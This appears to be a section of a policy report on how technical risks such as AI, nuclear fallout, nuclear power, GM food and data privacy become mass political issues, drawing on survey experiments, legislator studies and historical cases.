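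Culpepper and colleagues conclude that anger accounted for more than 99% of the article's effects, but a simple calculation from their own figures gives a smaller share for salience. Each extra point of anger went with 0.194 points of salience, so the 1.58-point rise in anger predicts a rise in salience of about 0.31 points, roughly 70% of the article's 0.44-point effect.

In the first survey, support for regulation rose by 0.32 points among people with little anger at technology companies and by 0.13 among people with a lot, so the article had not merely stirred up people who were already angry. Some of the difference may arise because angry people had less room to move up a five-point scale.

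The link between salience and action matters most for politics, but the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers divided readers of the scandal article by whether the issue had become more important to them since the first survey. Those who now cared more also reported being much more willing to act, though from a very low starting point. They trusted government less than other readers did and felt less able to influence big business. Culpepper and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that scandals can activate people who normally ignore politics, which would be an example of Key's latent opinion becoming active.

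Ordinary variation in people's answers would also produce some of this pattern. Suppose a man usually rates most things 3 but ticked 2 throughout the first survey because he was in a hurry. When he goes back to 3 in the second survey, he will appear to have become more politically engaged, whatever he read. The researchers could estimate how much of the pattern comes from people like him by looking at those who read about the retailer and whose salience also rose.

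The same caution applies to the changes between the paper's two surveys. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, strong support for regulation rose from 36% to 50%. Among progressives who read it, strong support rose from 53% to 63%, so at least half of each group now strongly supported regulation. Part of each rise may have happened without the article, because these figures only track the same readers over time. The random comparison with the other readers shows that the article increased support, but by itself it does not show that the article created a majority.

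### Which messages about AI move people

Experiments on AI have mostly tested warnings. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could cause human extinction).

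Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. Like Gallup's open question, it prevents people from rating everything highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough to rank the messages reliably.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by the three messages about children, which had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health also scored badly, mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The other two messages on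 that theme scored about zero, meaning people chose them as best and worst about equally often.

This method can only compare messages with one another. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of the 18 messages must average about zero, and some must be negative however persuasive they all are. Jobs came first and existential risk last, but the ranking does not show how many people would act on either theme, for example by contacting their legislators. With only three messages per theme, a better sentence about extinction might also have changed the order, as the chatbot therapist message did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this explains reactions to AI. The ranking alone cannot settle campaigners'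 disagreement about which messages to use.

Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

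Participants who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become consistently less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. Whether or not they had read the headlines, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

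One result did point to distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests will look significant by chance even if every true effect is zero. After correction for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3, calculated from the reported p-value. A fall of more than about 0.2 points is therefore unlikely.

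Participants rated each kind of risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about the other, but a legislative committee with time for three hearings a year has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals. It leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

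Longer arguments can change some people's estimates of the danger. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued his case for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went on largely unimpeded.

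Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers used the middle of each, so the median rises by 20 points if the median person moves from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up.

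| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most, although there were only 15 of them. Two experts, 20% of the expert group, lowered their estimates. The study had no control group, but outside news is unlikely to have changed many opinions in about an hour. A bigger worry is that people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they ought to report a higher number, even anonymously.

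The audience was also unusual. About 180 people chose to attend, and only half answered both surveys. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll that used the same wording. Nearly half said they had heard a great deal about the arguments or were experts. The audience resembled the attentive public more than the mass public, and people who never follow AI probably would not have attended.

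### Emails, polls and phone calls to legislators

Legislators' offices receive far more messages than they can answer, so a campaigner first needs an office to open the email. Daniel Schiff, who also compared tweets by the public and by Congress, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested what gets emails opened. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes their field experiment with more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each office one of six emails about AI, chosen at random.

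Some emails told a story, for example about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a third kind described the think tank. Each kind had one version about technological competition and one about ethics. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link, registered for a webinar for legislators that December, or attended it.

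Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28%, a difference small enough that Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equal. These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices would have responded anyway. If 10% would have engaged with the plain email, the story would raise the share to 13.4%, or roughly 34 more offices per thousand emails. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this held regardless of party.

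Culpepper traced much of business's power in quiet politics to its expertise. If legislators' offices open emails with a well-chosen story as often as emails with a technical fact sheet, groups without engineers can get a legislator's attention too. But a click takes a second and may come from an aide, and the experiment did not track whether anyone in those offices sponsored a bill or changed a vote. Companies' expertise may still decide the result when a committee argues over how to define a powerful model.

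Engagement was higher in professional legislatures, which have full-time staff, than in those that meet for about a month a year, even though legislatures with few staff probably need outside information most. It was also higher in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when AI was hardly a partisan issue. The researchers then invited 7,355 legislators to a survey about AI policy. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report that only 129 offices replied, about 2%. The replies showed broad support from both parties, even for some fairly controversial rules, though offices that answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in it than most. Jacobson and colleagues also think there is now less room for agreement, as AI has become tied to issues that already divided the parties and lobbying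 has become better organised. A story about a wrongful arrest, for example, might now get opposite reactions from the two parties.

Legislators can also respond to information about their own voters. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about spending proposals that their governor wanted a special summer session to pass. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's 112 legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Because the legislators were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that some vote against their districts because they don't know what their constituents want. However, the experiment covered only one session in one state, with at most 56 legislators in each group.

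Legislators talk to one another, so one who received the results could pass them to a colleague who did not. Both might then change their votes, and comparing the two groups would underestimate the effect. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the New Mexico data and concluded that the total effect was about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. Coppock later found a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close ideologically. In a correction to the paper, Coppock (2016) withdrew the conclusion because there was too little evidence that legislators had influenced their colleagues' votes. The withdrawal does not affect Butler and Nickerson's original result.

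A later attempt to inform legislators was much less successful. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' views, based on a large 2016 national survey. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in one experiment and 2.3% in another. Those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

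The two studies may have found different results because Butler and Nickerson sent legislators poll results on a question they were about to vote on, while Kalla and Porter asked them to visit a website about policies in general. One study also measured votes, while the other measured beliefs. For AI, this suggests that a poll of one district about one bill, delivered before the vote, would influence legislators more than a website of national figures. Legislators may also know less about their voters' views on AI than on older subjects, and so have more to learn from a poll. A poll showing 70% support for "guardrails" may not have the same effect, because it gives legislators no reason to connect that support with the bill on the agenda.

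Phone calls from constituents are another source of information. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole studied them in a field experiment on legislative voting, published in 2015. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) summarize this line of research as showing that even a few dozen calls can change how legislators vote.

A few dozen callers could come from a very small issue public. In a state legislative district with 60,000 adults, an issue public of 1% would have 600 members, and only 6% of them would need to call to produce 36 calls. In Arnold's account, legislators need to know which side a voter takes and how likely the voter is to act on it. Polls measure the first, while calls give some evidence of the second. Since polls already show large majorities for AI rules, calls may give legislators more useful information. They may work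 less well on an issue where companies and campaigners both organise callers.

### What politicians believe voters want

Politicians who rely on the people who contact them can end up with a distorted picture of everyone else. Broockman and Skovron analysed 3,765 surveys completed in 2012 and 2014 by American politicians, most of them state legislators or candidates for state legislatures. They compared the politicians' estimates of the share of their constituents who supported particular policies with estimates of actual opinion, which for 2014 came from a national survey of 56,200 people.

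Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were. On gun control the error exceeded 20 percentage points. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats. Even in districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, Republican politicians thought on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one. Candidates and sitting legislators made similar errors, and the errors persisted in very competitive districts, where politicians have the most reason to know their voters.

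These politicians usually knew when their district was more liberal than others, but they placed all the districts too far to the right. Suppose 80%, 60% and 40% of voters in three districts support a gun law, and each politician guesses 20 points too low. Their guesses of 60%, 40% and 20% put the districts in the right order, but the politician in the middle district thinks most voters oppose a law that most of them want. If each politician votes as they think the majority wishes, the votes will be responsive to opinion but still go against the majority in that district.

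Broockman and Skovron suspect that the error comes largely from which citizens contact politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. In earlier decades, when the parties' supporters contacted politicians at more similar rates, politicians did not seem to make the same error. The survey alone can't prove this explanation, but the phone call experiments make it more plausible by showing that contact affects how legislators vote.

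The political scientists Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found in 2019 that congressional staff also misjudge constituents' opinions. Staff write the memos and answer the phones, so their errors can reach a member of Congress who has never seen a poll. Later work casts some doubt on whether the errors always lean the same way. In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites misperceive the public*, the researcher Alex Furnas discusses a newer study that confirms the earlier finding that people in politics tend to assume the public shares their opinions, but gives less support to a general conservative bias in their perceptions.

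None of this research asked about AI. If politicians and their aides assume that voters think as they do, their own views of AI will determine which way they err. Most of them are graduates, who tend to accept AI's risks more readily than other people, so they might underestimate how much their constituents dislike a new data centre. If they instead judge opinion by who contacts them, an active minority of opponents could make a district look more hostile to AI than it is. Researchers could test both possibilities by asking legislators to estimate local opinion on a specific AI bill, as Broockman and Skovron did for guns.

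### Effects that last, and effects that fade

Participants in the Cambridge Analytica experiment read the article and answered questions in the same survey, and Culpepper and colleagues did not measure how they felt a month later. The results give only a hint about whether the effect lasts. The scandal had been front-page news in all four countries five years earlier, yet a single article still raised readers' anger and the salience of technology rules. Either many people had missed the news in 2018, or its effect had largely worn off by 2023, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. Laws had followed in the meantime in California and the European Union.

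An experiment also guarantees that people see the article. Outside an experiment, most people will skip it, and those who read it will often already follow the subject. If one adult in five read a similar story about an AI company and reacted as the participants did, average salience would rise by about 0.09 points, not 0.44. Repeated coverage could raise that figure by reaching people who missed the first story.

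Readers in the experiment also had no other news to think about. Culpepper and colleagues cite research by Funck and McCabe, which found that a political scandal lowered a candidate's support by 12 to 26 percentage points when voters knew only the candidate's party. The effect often disappeared when voters knew much more about the candidate. An AI company facing a scandal would publish its own account, and other stories, such as the war or the price of petrol, might lead the news by the evening.

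The salience question had the same weakness as the rating questions in the 2026 polls, because it asked about one subject on its own. Asking people to name their most important issue after reading would have shown whether any of them now put technology ahead of prices.

One longer experiment suggests that the effects of repeated persuasion do not always accumulate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot quietly argue against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A short experiment that makes people concentrate on an argument may therefore greatly overstate the effect of arguments they meet in passing. The participants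 were also unusual people. Of the 4.97 million registered voters invited by email, 4,423 enrolled, or fewer than one in a thousand.

As in the Seismic Foundation's survey, people's stated willingness to act is weak evidence of what they will do. The experiments on legislators measure clicks and votes instead, but they cover only one webinar invitation or one session in one state. A better test for AI would combine experiments on citizens and legislators. Researchers could publicise a real AI failure in randomly chosen districts, offer residents a real petition, and ask the same people about AI again three months later, after other news had replaced the story. They could then check whether legislators from those districts voted differently on the next AI bill.

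## Technical risks that became mass political issues

A technical risk can take a decade or more to concern voters and then change the law. No experiment follows people for that long, so the main evidence on the whole process is historical. At first, few people outside laboratories and government offices followed the issues of fallout from nuclear tests, civil nuclear power, genetically modified food and data privacy. Each later worried enough voters to make governments act, usually after specialists and campaigners had been arguing for years.

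### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The people who made nuclear weapons were the first to know about fallout. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built the weapons and later also licensed nuclear power stations, began secret studies of fallout in 1949. In 1953 it started Project Sunshine, which measured strontium-90 in human bones. The body absorbs this radioactive product of nuclear explosions much as it absorbs calcium, so it can reach children's bones through milk.

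Most people first heard of fallout after 1 March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew fell ill, one died that September, and many Japanese shoppers stopped buying tuna.

Concern in the United States grew more slowly, and scientists did much to spread it. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth so that a laboratory could measure the strontium-90 in them. They collected about 300,000 teeth over the next twelve years. Parents who had never read a paper on radiation could see measurements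 from children in their own city.

Diplomats had drafted a nuclear test ban treaty before the final negotiations began. American, British and Soviet officials had been discussing a ban in Geneva since 1958, but they could not agree on inspections to catch secret underground tests. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two drafts, one banning all tests and one allowing underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. In July 1963 the three governments settled on a version of the narrower draft in less than two weeks, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

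The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and fallout levels dropped. It did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and all the later ones were underground. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

It is uncertain how much public fear contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had alarmed both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty banned only the tests that spread fallout, as we would expect if governments were responding to frightened parents. But each side could also detect those tests without inspecting the other's territory, so the treaty's scope fits either explanation.

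The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted much longer than the movement for it. The historian Paul Boyer called his 1984 article about the following years *From Activism to Apathy*. Many parents had feared strontium-90 in milk, and once governments had largely dealt with the fallout, campaigners for disarmament lost much of their audience.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be too cheap to meter, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) write in their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*. This enthusiasm helped the industry avoid scrutiny. Cairney (2011) explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that the public was keen on the new technology and supported government backing for it, but then paid less attention. That left the details to the Atomic Energy Commission, a few congressional committees and the companies' own experts.

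Scientists inside this arrangement were among the first to challenge it. From 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the AEC's laboratory in Livermore, California, argued in articles, books and testimony that the low levels of radiation from reactors operating normally would increase cancer and genetic damage. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, they made the case very forcefully, and in 1971 the AEC proposed stricter limits on radioactive releases.

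Local opponents could use this research at each plant's public licensing hearings, although they had to argue about fairly mundane problems, such as routine radiation and the hot water that plants discharged into lakes and rivers. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how protesters against Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire learned each plant's faults and the law governing it. Like an issue public, they cared enough to campaign, and they knew as much as the best-informed members of an attentive public.

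Opponents of nuclear power also went to court. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh environmental damage properly before licensing a reactor. That same year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), 58% of Americans said they would accept a nuclear plant in their community. Opponents were therefore winning concessions from courts and regulators while most people still supported the technology.

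To date the industry's loss of control, Baumgartner and Jones coded articles from the *New York Times* and the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, and compared them with records of congressional hearings. According to Cairney's summary of their findings, opposition grew from the late 1960s, and by the 1970s negative articles were beginning to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took up the subject, and their attention became more critical. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Baumgartner and Jones call this process "subsystem collapse", in which groups that do not generally support an industry gain a critical part in decisions about it, according to their definition as quoted on the web page *Subsystem collapse*.

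On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more than 100,000 people left the area. *Nuclear Power*, a commentary from the time, cites a *New York Times*/CBS News poll in which 56% of Americans were unwilling to have a nuclear plant in their community and 38% were willing, down 20 points from 1971. Some of the fall must be due to the controversy of the intervening eight years, and the two polls may have worded the question differently.

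Lichter reports in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* that Congress and regulators held even more hearings in the years after the 1979 accident, and that the tone grew sharper. He cautions that this does not show that officials had become as wary of nuclear power as the public. Press tone and hearings moved in the same direction before and after 1979, which suggests that the accident strengthened an existing trend.

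The industry was also in financial trouble. *Nuclear Power in America after Three Mile Island* (1979), written about two weeks after the accident, lists lower forecasts of electricity demand, longer construction times and rising costs as the main reasons for doubt about the industry's future. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978. Stricter regulation may have added to the delays and costs, so the economic and political causes are hard to separate.

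The new scrutiny may have made plants safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that plants that spent 1% longer under review for an operating licence later had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month. If the same relation held for large changes, doubling the review time would go with roughly a quarter fewer events. Plants that spent longer under review may also have had newer designs or more experienced operators, in which case the reviews account for less of the difference.

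Strict enforcement lasted until about the 1990s, when, according to The Nation, a Republican Congress turned against it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission survived, which fits Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which agencies created at a time of public concern tend to outlast that concern.

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the accident as a guide to how Americans might respond if AI visibly caused serious but not catastrophic damage. It recommends that people who work on AI governance try to influence media coverage before such an event. The timing of the press and committee data supports this advice, as does the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, twelve days before the accident. The data fit less well with the essay's claim that the public became worried after the accident and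 then won stricter regulation, because the industry had lost much of its protection by 1974.

### Genetically modified food after BSE

Nuclear power had critics inside the AEC, and its radiation could be measured. When genetically modified (GM) food reached European shops, nobody had shown that it had harmed anyone. Ecologists and environmental groups had raised the possibility of damage to wild plants and insects, and since 1990 European law had required companies to get approval before releasing a GM organism. Few shoppers were interested in these risks. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a tomato purée that was clearly labelled as GM and cheaper than its rivals, and it sold well.

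Public attention to genetically modified (GM) food came from an unrelated disaster. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had been spreading among British cattle since the 1980s, while ministers insisted that beef was safe. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease in young people. More than 170 people in Britain eventually died of it. Late in 1996 the first shipments of American GM soya arrived mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. They had just learned that officials could be wrong about the safety of beef, and now had to rely on similar officials to judge the safety of soya.

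In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. His institute suspended him, but in early 1999 British newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein foods", though the Royal Society later judged his work flawed. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands within months. The mass public could influence GM food by refusing to buy it, an option it lacked with nuclear tests. A shopper can reject a product without voting, writing to anyone or thinking the subject very important.

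The existing approval law let national governments act at once. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. By then it had created a food safety agency and required labels on food when more than 0.9% of an ingredient was genetically modified.

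These restrictions have lasted longer than the newspaper campaigns. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the freeze had caused undue delay, but in 2015 the EU let member states ban growing GM crops even after approval, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers still feed their animals imported GM soya, and the meat needs no GM label. As with the test ban, governments dealt most firmly with the part of the problem that people noticed. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that GM crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, so the strength and duration of a public reaction can be a poor guide to the size of a risk.

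In *The Dynamics of Technical Controversy* (1981), the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed a general explanation for such reactions. Drawing on disputes over fluoridated water and nuclear power, he argued that opposition to a technology rises and falls with the amount of media coverage, even when the coverage is balanced. Balanced coverage can still show experts disagreeing about whether a tomato is safe, and a shopper who sees this may reasonably buy a different one.

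British surveys of opinion on GM food give Mazur partial support. *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer et al., 2002) found that people saw more risk in GM food when reporting peaked and less once it declined. They also saw fewer benefits during the peak, and this had not recovered a year later. Coverage of GM food in 1999 was often hostile, so the surveys cannot show that balanced coverage would have had the same effect. The same problem arises with nuclear power, because a 13-year study of seven American news outlets, described by the Los Angeles Times, found that their coverage of it was predominantly negative.

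Baumgartner and Jones emphasise the tone of coverage, while Mazur emphasises the amount, and the two views imply different advice for companies. In the summer of 1998 Monsanto, the American company behind the GM soya, spent about £1 million on advertisements to reassure the British. Its own pollster reported that autumn that public support was collapsing. If Mazur is right, such campaigns prolong the disputes they are meant to settle. If tone matters more, Monsanto's mistake may have been a weak message or bad timing. One failed campaign is not enough evidence to show which view is right.

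### Data privacy before and after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook and some journalists knew about Cambridge Analytica long before most of the public did. In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that the consultancy was using data from Facebook users to help Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Facebook told the firm to delete the data, and few people noticed. In March 2018 a former employee went public with documents, and the story led the news in many countries.

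An earlier scandal rescued the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though people often connect the law with this one because it took effect two months later. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) gives the dates. On 2 June 2013, about 18 months after the European Commission proposed the law, its sponsor in the European Parliament complained that it had attracted more than 3,000 amendments, 80% of them from outside the EU. Four days later, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations that American intelligence agencies had access to data held by technology companies. Viviane Reding, the commissioner who had proposed the law, presented it as Europe's response. The Parliament passed it in March 2014 with only ten votes against.

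The same revelations produced no privacy law in the United States. Culpepper explains the contrast in Grossmann's interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). In Europe, the Parliament was already considering a bill, and politicians could blame a foreign government. In Washington, the surveillance agency worked for the president, and officials had no bill ready. By the time they had one, the commerce secretary was trying to repair relations with the technology companies and insisted on consulting them. The resulting proposal failed because privacy campaigners thought it was too weak and the companies thought it was too strong.

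The Cambridge Analytica scandal mattered more in California, where Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, was already collecting signatures to put a privacy law on the ballot. It convinced legislators that his measure would pass. Culpepper says they hurried to pass their own version in 2018 because they could amend an ordinary law later, and companies immediately set about weakening it. Mactaggart responded in 2020 with a second ballot measure, more than fifty pages long, which legislators could amend only to make it stronger. It won about 56% of the vote.

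Culpepper also credits the scandal with helping the European competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, to push through two laws on large online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The EU did not adopt them until 2022, which left more time for other events to contribute.

California's law has survived, but companies have tried to stop it from becoming a national standard. In Virginia, according to Culpepper, Amazon wrote a weaker bill and a legislator introduced it almost unchanged. Twenty American states now have privacy laws, of which California's is by far the strongest and Utah's and Iowa's are the weakest. Companies could not undo California's law once voters there had noticed it, but they won milder laws in states where most voters were not paying attention, much as the theory of quiet politics predicts.

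### What a scandal needs

Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, use the privacy laws among other cases in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026). They argue that large companies usually get their way, but that a corporate scandal can change this by arousing latent opinion. As Lee explains to Grossmann, a scandal gives everyone the same information at the same time and makes a complicated subject simple. It also makes people angry and lets them see that others are angry too. Politicians then fear a reaction they cannot measure. Reform also needs a policy entrepreneur, who in their cases has usually been promoting the measure for years.

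Culpepper and Lee's clearest example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial law of 2010. Republicans were still blocking the bill in the Senate two years after the financial crisis. Senator Carl Levin's staff went through about two million emails from the bank Goldman Sachs and found employees calling an investment "shitty" while the bank was selling it to clients. On 27 April, Levin questioned the bank's executives for eleven hours. When he asked the chief financial officer how he felt about the emails, the man replied, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email." Republican opposition gave way almost at once, and the law passed within three months. Culpepper and Lee stress that nobody in Congress changed their mind about the bill's content, but voting against it had become too embarrassing.

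Latent opinion explains a good deal about GM food. Distrust created by BSE turned against a different product, which would make little sense if people had reacted only to evidence about soya. Latent opinion also fits privacy, since few Europeans were campaigning about data before Snowden's leaks. In the interview *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, Kempf (2026) asked whether scandals change opinions or only activate them. Culpepper answered that they do some of both, but that the views are largely there already. However, researchers usually identify latent opinion after the event. Unless someone measures it beforehand, the theory can explain any reform or failure by assuming that the opinion was or was not there.

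The evidence gives less support to the theory's claim that a scandal is necessary. American nuclear regulation changed most between 1969 and 1974, when scientists, local groups and judges were wearing down the Atomic Energy Commission without a shocking event. Nine years passed between the *Lucky Dragon* incident and the test ban, and the treaty depended on the Soviet government as well as on public feeling. Mass attention can therefore build slowly, and organised challengers can win much of what they want before it peaks.

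Policy entrepreneurs were present in all four cases, but also in many cases where reform failed. Simon's *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy* reports Lee's example of Sheldon Whitehouse, who has given a speech on climate change in the US Senate about 300 times. He had been giving it for three years when a scandal broke over the oil company Exxon in 2015, yet Culpepper and Lee see no effect of that scandal on American climate policy. Entrepreneurs may be necessary for reform, but their presence is not enough to predict whether a particular scandal will lead to it.

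Culpepper and Lee attribute the failures mainly to party loyalty. Journalists revealed that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s while the company stressed uncertainty in public. When Culpepper and Lee showed people the story years later, British, French and German readers wanted more regulation, but American Republicans did not change their minds. Most Americans had already formed their views on the climate, so the scandal had few undecided people to rouse.

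The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 is a harder case for the theory, because more than 70% of people said they knew little about cryptocurrency and so should have been open to persuasion. Republicans and Democrats agreed that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty of fraud, but disagreed about what had allowed it. Prospect reports that 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans. The figure was 42% among Democrats who first heard the news from a left-leaning outlet and 12% among Republicans who first heard it from a right-leaning one. Some of this gap may exist because people choose outlets that suit their views. Even so, a scandal on a subject new to voters can split them by party if the press gives them different explanations.

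Prospect's reviewer suspects that corporate scandals have lost their power for this reason, and notes that the book's best examples are all at least ten years old. California's privacy laws of 2018 and 2020 are more recent, so the objection is slightly overstated. But California has ballot measures and one dominant party, which make it easier to turn anger into law there than in a divided Congress.

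Culpepper told Kempf that AI could produce a scandal larger than any in the book, such as through lost jobs, a financial crash or an attack that shut down hospitals. Opinion on AI is still unsettled enough for the theory to apply, but the FTX case suggests that opinion could settle within days of a disaster, as rival outlets explain whose fault it was.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Fallout | Nuclear power | GM food | Data privacy |
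|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Fishermen and Marshall Islanders | Families who fled the area | None, but BSE had killed people | Millions of users, few with obvious harm |
| Blamed organisation | AEC and the nuclear powers | AEC, then the plant's owner | Monsanto | Facebook and Cambridge Analytica |
| Challengers already organised | Scientists and peace groups | Scientists and local opponents | Environmental and consumer groups | Privacy campaigners |
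| Measure already prepared | Draft treaty of 1962 | Regulator already in place in 1979 | Approval law of 1990 | Draft GDPR and Californian ballot measure |
| New place to decide | International talks | Courts and licensing hearings | EU votes and supermarkets | European Parliament and Californian ballot |

The cases differ most in whether they had visible victims. Fallout had them from the start, while privacy reached the front pages with hardly any. Lee expected stories about individual victims to move people more than a plain account of what a company had done, but in the experiments behind the book the two kinds of story mostly had similar effects. Victims may still matter in ways a survey experiment does not measure, such as by testifying to a committee or suing a company.

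In each case it was easier to assign blame, partly because one organisation had usually reassured people beforehand. Ministers had said beef was safe, and the US Atomic Energy Commission had promoted the reactors it was meant to regulate. An AI company that has promised its systems are safe would be easier to blame than one that has publicly described their dangers, though the public might still blame the second company for releasing them.

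Organised challengers and a prepared measure do more to explain what passed. According to Simon's interview with Lee, about 200 food-safety bills had died in Congress before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the Chicago meatpackers. Within months of the book's publication, Congress passed a law on a subject that had been on the agenda for years. Culpepper accepts that laws passed in anger often go too far in places and that governments later trim them. In 2018, for example, Congress lifted parts of Dodd-Frank for a group of medium-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

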